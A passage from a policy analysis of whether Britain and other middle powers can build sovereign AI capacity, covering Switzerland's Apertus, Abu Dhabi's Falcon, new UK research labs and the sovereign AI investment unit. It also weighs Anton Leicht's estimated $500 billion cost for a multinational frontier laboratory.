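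The Swiss money therefore bought trained people and a model that is useful for a limited range of jobs, but no say in what frontier labs build next. Schlag describes the aim as trustworthy AI for organisations to build on, not competition with private frontier models. Training a weaker model does not by itself show the testing skill that gets AISI early access. But before releasing its models, the Swiss team did test whether they would help with weapons and hacking, so it could probably supply good recruits to a testing body.

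### Abu Dhabi's laboratories

Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest of the seven emirates, came much closer to the frontier than Switzerland did, at least briefly. Its government owns the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), an applied research centre, and founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI).

TII released Falcon 180B in September 2023. It had 180 billion parameters and was the largest open-weight model at the time. Hugging Face, which hosted it, placed it between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on most tests. GPT-4 was then six months old and the best model in the world. TII trained Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens, using about 7 million GPU-hours on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon.

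A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. For Falcon 180B this gives about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over half of the 6.7 × 10²⁴ that the Swiss team estimates for the larger Apertus model. In 2023, that much computation was enough to train a model just behind the leaders. Two years later, nearly twice as much produced a model that was two years behind them. If a government plans a laboratory around the cost of last year's frontier model, its budget will probably be too small to match the frontier by the time the laboratory opens.

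TII did not try to keep up. Its later Falcon models were much smaller, and it promoted them for their efficiency. The largest model in the 2025 Falcon-H1 series had 34 billion parameters. MBZUAI has since trained a larger model, K2-V2, with 70 billion parameters. Like the Swiss team, MBZUAI publishes its data and methods. Xu and colleagues tested K2-V2 alongside Apertus 1.5. The table shows base models, before the further training that turns them into assistants.

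| Test | Apertus 1.5 70B | K2-V2 70B | OLMo 3 32B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.0 | 70.5 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| Reasoning (BBH) | 68.2 | 69.3 | 78.8 | 91.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 70.7 | 68.6 | 80.9 | 87.3 |
| Harder mathematics (Minerva) | 32.7 | 28.9 | 46.1 | 72.0 |
| Average of six multilingual tests | 52.3 | 49.0 | 46.4 | 53.6 |

The Swiss model, Apertus, and the Emirati model scored about the same in the Swiss team's comparison, although Abu Dhabi has far more money to spend than two Swiss universities. Both are far behind Alibaba's Qwen in reasoning and mathematics, even though Qwen has fewer than half as many parameters. The Swiss team may have chosen tests that suit Apertus, but that would not explain why both models did so much worse than Qwen.

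The UAE recruits most of its AI researchers from abroad. MBZUAI's president, Eric Xing, came from Carnegie Mellon University in the US, and in 2025 the university opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley, where it can hire people who do not want to move to the Gulf. MBZUAI has offered its graduate students full scholarships. The UAE also has no income tax, which helps it attract researchers who are willing to move. A British researcher on AISI's top salary of £145,000 takes home a little under £90,000 after tax and national insurance, so an employer in Abu Dhabi could match that take-home pay with a salary of about £90,000.

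People hired from abroad can also leave. Several of the engineers behind the first Falcon models came through LightOn, a French company that worked with TII, and three of them left in 2023 to found Adaptive ML, an AI start-up. Guilherme Penedo, who led the work on Falcon's web data, moved to Hugging Face and helped build FineWeb-2, the collection that supplied Apertus's multilingual text. Abu Dhabi therefore helped pay to train someone whose later work improved the Swiss model. This is good for science but a drawback for a government that wants to keep an advantage for itself.

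Abu Dhabi therefore got a nearly frontier model in 2023, ordinary open models since then, and a university that can keep training people. Any influence it has over frontier development more likely comes from its wealth. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, has bought shares in OpenAI and xAI, and American companies want to build data centres in the UAE. Falcon may have helped the UAE be taken seriously as a partner, but AI companies have a much more direct reason to listen to an investor or a data-centre host than to a rival with a weaker model.

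### SOFAIR and BOLD

Britain has chosen to fund research into new kinds of AI. In March 2026 the government invited proposals for one university laboratory, offering up to £40 million over six years. In June it picked two laboratories. David Barber of University College London (UCL) leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh. Jakob Foerster of Oxford leads the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), with UCL and Imperial College London.

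The two laboratories will share up to £60 million, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*. The announcement presents this as an expansion. Total funding rose by half, but the number of laboratories doubled, so the average for each fell from £40 million to £30 million, or £5 million a year. AISI's annual budget is about 13 times that. The laboratories will also get time worth tens of millions of pounds on public supercomputers, which may matter as much as the cash for this kind of work.

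Foerster avoids scale because Britain cannot win by outspending the largest companies on data and computing power. BOLD will look for systems that learn from less data, adapt to new situations and navigate physical spaces. Barber's reason is more technical. Today's leading models use similar designs and share basic faults, such as confidently giving false answers. SOFAIR will bring in mathematicians, statisticians and neuroscientists to look for other designs, preferably ones that run on ordinary computers.

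Blair and Hague gave Sentinel a similar objective in 2023, because companies were investing in the models that already sold. A university can test an unusual idea cheaply on a small model. The Apertus team, for example, combined a new mathematical function inside the network with a different training algorithm and other changes. In experiments on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, the team found that the combination made training 30% to 40% more efficient, and it then worked in a model with 70 billion parameters.

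That 40% gain is an excellent result, but it does not come close to offsetting a rival's hundredfold advantage in spending. Britain would need a much larger breakthrough. Many ideas that work in small models stop helping in large ones, and the laboratories may not have enough computing power to find out which of their ideas still work in large models.

Even a real breakthrough might not reduce Britain's dependence. SOFAIR plans to make its technology open source, so Google or OpenAI could adopt a better design within weeks and train it on far more chips. OpenAI similarly built ChatGPT on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. A design that ran well on cheap hardware could do more to reduce that dependence, because the companies' main advantage, their larger supply of chips, would matter less. SOFAIR's aim therefore suits British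 independence better than a general search for more capable AI would, though it is also very difficult.

The government relied on industry to judge the proposals. Raia Hadsell, a vice-president who leads frontier research at Google DeepMind, chaired the review panel, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane* announced in March. Someone in that job can tell which ideas companies have already tried and abandoned. But DeepMind is likely to recruit from both laboratories, and it has a commercial interest in which research receives public money. A panel with members from several companies and universities reduces this problem but does not remove it.

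So far Britain has mostly paid to train future researchers. Each laboratory must spend £2 million on at least ten doctoral students, or up to £200,000 per student. If their doctorates take about four years, the first will finish around 2030. Many may then go to DeepMind, whose main London site is a short walk from UCL. They would still be in Britain, and some might later move to AISI, but the government would have no right to their help.

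Neither laboratory has had time to produce a usable model, and neither has the job of examining the companies' models. Their influence on frontier development will depend on whether companies adopt their ideas. Adoption would give the laboratories influence over the technology, but not over when a company releases a model or who may use it.

### The Sovereign AI Unit

The £500 million Sovereign AI Unit is larger and more commercial. It invests public money in British AI start-ups and can offer each of them up to 1 million GPU-hours on public computers. The fund would have paid for about 13 days of OpenAI's research and development in 2025.

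A start-up with an allowance of a million GPU-hours could not train anything near the frontier. That is about 114 chips running for a year, or 4,096 chips for ten days. The larger Apertus model used six times as much in its main training run, and OpenAI used 700,000 GPU-hours just on automated searches for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

The computing allowance could still support a good deal of work. Computing needs grow roughly in line with the number of parameters, so training a model like the small Apertus from scratch would take about 700,000 GPU-hours on similar chips. Upgrading an existing 70-billion-parameter model, as the Swiss did, would take about 800,000. For a company that designs drugs or controls robots, where specialist data matter more than size, the allowance could cover most of the training it needs. This is also why the unit's offer favours new methods and specialised models,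 since the computing power would be wasted on an imitation of ChatGPT.

Unlike a research grant, an investment can earn money back and gives the state a stake in the company, but it does not guarantee that the company stays British. Google bought DeepMind, then a promising London start-up, in 2014, and a foreign company could also buy the best companies the unit invests in. The taxpayer would make a profit, but the technology and control over it would move abroad. If the purpose is sovereignty, the terms of each investment matter more than the size of the fund. The government could ask for a right to block a sale, or for a permanent licence to use the technology in public services.

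### Should Britain try to build at all?

The Tony Blair Institute has become more cautious since it proposed Sentinel. It now argues that Britain cannot compete in training frontier models and should prioritise open-source work and deployment, which means getting hospitals, schools and businesses to use AI well. This is mainly a change in priorities, because Sentinel was never meant to build the strongest models.

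The costs since 2023 support its judgement about training, as does the experience of Abu Dhabi, where TII had money, chips and a good model but still fell behind within two years. Most of the economic benefit of AI also probably goes to the people who use it. A hospital that reads scans faster gains whether the model comes from London or California, just as it gains from an imported scanner.

The opposing argument is that deployment makes dependence worse. The more deeply Britain builds American models into its tax offices and hospitals, the more harm another order like the one in June would do, and the threat of one would give Washington leverage in any dispute. On this view, Britain should build some capacity of its own in advance, because it could not assemble a team and a supercomputer in the week after a cut-off. Barber and Foerster both present their laboratories as a way to reduce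 dependence on a few suppliers.

The Tony Blair Institute's best answer is open-source work. A hospital that can switch from an American service to an open-weight model on its own computers is much less vulnerable to an export order. The government could require each department to test a substitute for its important systems every year and keep a copy ready. That would cost far less than a frontier laboratory, and Ticino already does something similar for translation.

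This works only as long as someone releases good open-weight models. The best now come from China, whose government could restrict them as the US government restricted Fable 5. Copies that Britain had already downloaded would keep working but become outdated. A small team that knows how to train models could keep them useful for longer by updating them with new data and fixing their faults. The Swiss did this kind of work with Apertus 1.5, though on their own model. Some advocates of public capacity want allied countries to go further and stay a steady distance behind the frontier, which would cost far more.

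Apertus also shows what Britain would probably get if it followed Lord Tarassenko's advice and spent millions of pounds training a national model. The model would be useful for sensitive documents and for languages such as Welsh, and the people who built it would gain skills that few public researchers have. The price would be reasonable for those benefits, but Britain could get most of the independence by adapting Apertus, which is free.

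## What a frontier laboratory shared by several countries would cost

A national model trained for a few million pounds would leave Britain dependent on American companies for the strongest AI. To end that dependence, Britain would need a laboratory as good as Anthropic or OpenAI. Neither Britain nor any other middle power (a country with real economic or diplomatic weight, other than the US and China) could afford one alone, but several together might be able to.

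*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that a frontier laboratory shared by several countries would cost about $500 billion over four years. The estimate is for a scenario in which the best models give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and no ally can rely on the US for access to them. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, wrote the essay in June, just after the US order against Anthropic. He counts himself among the sceptics of such projects.

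### Members and management

Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea but doubts they would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees and still hope to get more from Washington on their own. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access to the models without getting a vote.

The laboratory would work like a private company. A few founders with proven research judgement would run it and copy the structure of today's frontier labs, since no other structure has produced a frontier model. Each member government would appoint a "project czar" of roughly ministerial rank, with a team modelled on the British taskforce that became AISI. The czars would explain the project to their governments, pass on the governments' firm requirements, and keep officials out of the technical work. This would protect the researchers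 better than anything CAISI has, though a treasury that had put in $100 billion would probably want more influence than a go-between would give it.

The member states would own the company, an arrangement Leicht compares to Airbus, the European aircraft maker. They would carry the early risk and could sell some of their shares later if the laboratory succeeded. A member that left early would lose its stake.

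### Where the $500 billion would go

Leicht's separate estimates add up to roughly his headline figure.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million AI chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Political support at home | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
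| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

He warns that his numbers for chips and data centres might be "off by a lot" and claims only to have the order of magnitude right.

Computing accounts for more than half the cost. Leicht's benchmark is the computing power that one major American lab already plans to add. A new laboratory would need fewer chips to serve customers, since it would have few at first, but it might need more for research. He thinks reports of Chinese models trained for a few million dollars are misleading because those figures cover only one final training run. They leave out the experiments before it, much of the later training, and the AI agents that do part of the research.

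The chips would need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. With their buildings, they would cost between $92,000 and $100,000 each, including a premium for inexperience and for entering a crowded market. In the meantime, the project would take over public supercomputers and rent whatever other computing capacity it could find. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent one large cluster from xAI, so $25 billion would last 20 months at that rate. Leicht does not estimate the value of the research that other scientists could not do without those supercomputers.

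The $80 billion for political support is, in his words, "effectively a package of bribes". It would shield households and industry from higher electricity prices, pay regions that host data centres, and compensate people who lose out as the project advances. This is probably the least certain figure in the estimate, because nobody knows how voters would react to a public project to build a technology many of them fear.

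The spending would continue after the first four years. Leicht thinks the laboratory might deploy a frontier model about two years after its launch, but that the model would help for only about three months unless the laboratory kept improving. American labs pay for much of that work with customer revenue, but the coalition would have to subsidise it and might have to push its own companies to buy the laboratory's models.

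### Why a public project pays in cash

Leicht divides the staff into three groups and adds the cost of buying them out of their current jobs. The last column below is calculated by division.

| Group | People | Cost over four years | Average per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | About 7 | $2.5 billion | $89 million |
| Senior researchers | About 150 | $10 billion | $17 million |
| Other technical staff | About 3,000 | $40 billion | $3.3 million |
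| Compensation for forfeited shares | | At least $10 billion | |

A frontier AI company can pay its staff partly in shares, which cost it no cash when it issues them. Shares in the public laboratory would be much less attractive, because governments would own most of it and might not sell any for years, so the laboratory would have to make up the difference in cash. It would also have to compensate recruits for shares they give up by leaving their current employer, since lab employees usually receive their shares over several years and lose any they haven't yet received when they leave.

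The figure for ordinary technical staff looks realistic, as it is close to what OpenAI's British arm spends per employee. The $10 billion figure for senior researchers does not match Leicht's own assumptions. He proposes to pay them $5–8 million a year, which comes to $3–4.8 billion over four years. Correcting this would lower the total by little more than 1%.

### Checking the estimate

In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), which later supported the EU's laboratory, proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, with a budget of €30–35 billion over three years. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, itemises €31.5 billion of this: €24.5 billion for chips, networking and buildings, €4.5 billion for staff, €1.5 billion for energy and €1 billion for other running costs. The plan has about as many staff as Leicht's, 3,000, but at an average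 of €500,000 each a year. It also includes 200,000 Nvidia "superchips", which contain 400,000 AI chips in total. Leicht's project would need 7.5 times as many.

Part of the gap comes from timing. Juijn and colleagues chose a number they thought would be competitive in 2026, while Leicht was trying to match what an American lab will have several years later. Their aims also differed. Juijn and colleagues advised the EU to pursue between three and ten neglected lines of research into trustworthy AI rather than try to beat American companies at their own methods, so their laboratory could do valuable work even if it never caught up. Leicht thinks a project that fails to reach the frontier is not worth pursuing as a response to American control.

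*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Yoshua Bengio, is more optimistic about cost. It projects that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. It concludes that middle powers could probably produce frontier models with computers they already have, plan to build or could soon acquire, though keeping up would take much more computing power. But as the paper acknowledges, a lab needs many training runs and experiments for each model it releases. Abecassis and colleagues also expected the EU to have five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, and the first is now unlikely to open before the second half of 2028.

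OpenAI's accounts suggest that Leicht is closer to the truth. According to Reuters' *OpenAI posts steep losses even as quarterly revenue rises to $10 billion*, the company had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its costs were therefore about $21 billion, nearly 25% more than in the previous quarter. Leicht's project would spend an average of $31 billion a quarter, which is of the same order of magnitude. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI also serves a huge number of customers and rents much of its computing power, while the project would buy its own chips.

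Anthropic had about $17.6 billion in costs that quarter and $17 billion in revenue, according to Jin in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. A taxpayer-funded laboratory would therefore compete with a company whose customers cover almost all its costs.

Existing public plans are far smaller. Seven EU states are considering enough GPU-hours for their new laboratory to keep about 11,400 chips running continuously. Leicht's project would need about 260 times as many chips.

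### The chips come from the US

The US could stop the project by blocking chip sales to it. Nearly all suitable chips come from American companies, mostly Nvidia, and the Commerce Department already controls their export. Leicht finds it hard to believe that a government that restricted Fable 5 would let foreigners buy 3 million chips to build their own version.

Chip controls can slow a developer even when its country has a chip industry. In autumn 2026 the US tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, then postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The US has sometimes hesitated to cut off China's chip supply for fear of pushing it to develop better chips of its own. It has less reason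 to worry about this with Europe, which could not replace Nvidia's chips within a few years.

Leicht's answer is a "coercion shield", meaning that the coalition would withhold chipmaking supplies if the US blocked chip sales. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can produce the most advanced chips, South Korea makes memory that those chips need, and Japan makes other equipment. Losing these supplies would hurt Nvidia directly, so it would have a strong reason to lobby Washington on the project's behalf. Leicht also hopes that American officials will not take the project seriously until it has its chips.

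The blogger guywj replied in *The Future's Not Set* that ASML has brought Europe almost no leverage so far and has attracted American pressure, because the US can retaliate in defence, finance and trade. guywj would build the same coalition but first use its combined leverage to bargain for access to American models. If that worked, the members would save $500 billion. If it failed, they would at least know whether they could hold together under pressure. Bargaining first seems better, because a coalition too weak to win access to a product that American companies want to sell is unlikely to protect a rival laboratory for four years.

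### Keeping the members together

The US could undermine the coalition by offering just one member large data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. Leicht names Britain as a likely candidate and doubts that it would refuse.

He wants members to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start, with no way to get them back. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said they should put all the money in "one pot" on the first day. This would deter a government from leaving to save money.

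It would do much less to hold the coercion shield together. The Dutch government could leave its money in the shared fund and still refuse to block ASML's exports if the US threatened to cut military or intelligence cooperation. The shield would also be weakest at the start, because the countries Leicht expects to stay out include Japan and South Korea, which make the memory and much of the other equipment.

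### AI agents as research staff

Frontier labs increasingly use their own AI agents to do research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

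A new laboratory would have no such agents of its own. If each of its 3,000 technical staff used as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher, 18 months of usage would cost about $2.7 billion, close to Leicht's $3 billion. That looks affordable, at least if usage stops rising. It is less certain that other labs would sell access to their agents. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier models, and labs can keep their best agents for themselves.

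The newcomer could begin with open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports results from a test of models doing tasks on a computer's command line. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored almost as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and roughly four points below Opus 4.8, and each test cost less than a fifth as much. Agents like this would make the newcomer's researchers much more productive, but rivals with better agents would still pull further ahead. Leicht expects this problem to ease once the project has built its own agents, but to be permanent for a laboratory that never reaches the frontier.

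### The argument against a fast follower

A fast follower is a developer that stays a steady distance behind the frontier without trying to reach it. Leicht thinks this approach, which many people see as a sensible compromise, is a poor one whatever the US does. If the US locks down the best models because they bring decisive power, a weaker model will not protect anyone. If the US keeps selling them, allies can buy something better for much less money.

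He also doubts that a follower could keep up. A follower that did all its own research would cost nearly as much as a frontier lab. A cheaper one would have to learn from the leaders, for example through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), which works only while outsiders can use the stronger model.

Developers of open-weight models have so far followed the frontier fairly closely. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. A follower's lag grows between releases. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its developer released the weights a month earlier.

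Other evidence suggests a larger gap. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for. Raschka also could not count unreleased models. If Leicht's fears came true, labs would release none of their strongest models, and outsiders would not know how far behind they were.

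Distillation also seems to have contributed. The blogger thezvi judged in July, in *On Kimi K3*, that an earlier Kimi model owed some, but far from all, of its ability to distillation from Claude. American labs have since made distillation harder. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that their defences, together with the chip restrictions, could widen the Chinese lag to nine months.

Leicht seems too pessimistic about cost. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites private AI investment of almost $286 billion in the US in 2025 and a reported $12.4 billion in China. The Chinese figure leaves out state funding, and distillation saved some money, but Chinese companies have evidently followed the frontier on a small fraction of American spending.

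He also considers only full access and complete denial, but most of what happened in 2026 fell in between. The June order removed Fable 5 from the market for 18 days, and a model three months behind would have been a good substitute for most everyday work. If the US made allies wait six months for each new model, a laboratory three months behind would halve the delay. It would also limit how much an American supplier could charge, and hospitals and tax offices could keep using their own copies of its models during a dispute.

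A laboratory that trails the frontier would help much less where a short lead is decisive. For example, a defender with a three-month-old model might miss software flaws that an attacker's newer model could find. Leicht is right that only a frontier model would solve this problem.

For now, governments do not need to pay for a follower lab, because they can download Kimi and Ergo. A public follower would become useful if governments did not trust Chinese models, found a six-month lag too long, or expected companies to stop releasing strong open models. Abecassis and colleagues think security agencies will push for an end to these releases as the models become more dangerous. That possibility strengthens the case for a small public team that can maintain open models. Leicht supports encouraging private followers through ordinary economic policy, so he mainly objects to presenting a follower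 as a route to sovereignty.

### Would another laboratory make AI more dangerous?

Safety researchers have a different reason to oppose the project. Frontier labs already compete to release models quickly, and another well-funded competitor could make them less willing to stop for safety tests. It would also make any agreement to slow down harder to reach.

In November 2026, the labs were discussing an agreement on common limits. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI published figures on its training progress and proposed a common measure to inform shared safety standards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped the field could agree to such limits. A coalition that had just spent hundreds of billions of dollars on catching up would be reluctant to accept limits that left it behind.

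Supporters reply that a public laboratory could be more careful because it would not have to please investors or win customers every quarter, and its owners could order it to stop. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a responsible public project could also attract researchers who dislike how the companies behave, and so push the companies to improve. Governments with a frontier laboratory would also have more influence over international rules than those that only buy models.

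Whether public ownership restrained the laboratory would depend on who had the power to stop it. CFG's later blueprint, *Building CERN for AI* (2025), leaves ultimate control with the member countries and adds two independent expert boards, one to check that the work serves the laboratory's mission and one to oversee how it scales up and deploys its models. Leicht's czars, by contrast, are supposed to warn governments that come too close to holding up progress. CFG's design is better suited to restraining a race. Leicht's is better suited to catching up quickly, but a coalition that adopted it could not count on much restraint, especially since he expects every delay to raise the price.

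### Who would pay

Leicht does not expect any of this to happen. He told 80,000 Hours that probably no treasury would happily pay its share, since the project has no clear way to earn the money back and is vulnerable to pressure from voters and Washington. He also thought a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost, as chips became scarcer and the labs pulled further ahead. By that estimate, the price was already about $600 billion in December 2026.

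In the same interview he imagined treasury ministers borrowing $100 billion each. For Britain that would be about £19 billion a year for four years, or roughly 280 times AISI's annual budget. Britain could borrow that much in an emergency, but ministers would have to explain to voters why they were spending it on a laboratory that might fail, when American models were still available to buy.

Leicht would rather see allies make themselves useful to the US. In February he and Dean Ball argued that middle powers should compete to make the best use of frontier AI in their governments and economies (Leicht and Ball, 2026, *The Race Worth Winning*). He proposes that countries offer American labs sites for large data centres in exchange for the same commercial access to models that US customers have. The labs would then have a reason to lobby Washington against restrictions. He thinks a lab might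 agree if a country could get a gigawatt of capacity running within one to two years.

Britain has already had trouble with a broader deal of this kind, a technology agreement with the US that was meant to bring new data centres. In December 2025 the US brought food safety standards into the negotiations, and OpenAI later backed away from its part of the plan, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Leicht therefore prefers contracts with the labs to deals with the US government. He says he would support the $500 billion project if Washington blocked such contracts and allied governments were willing to pay.
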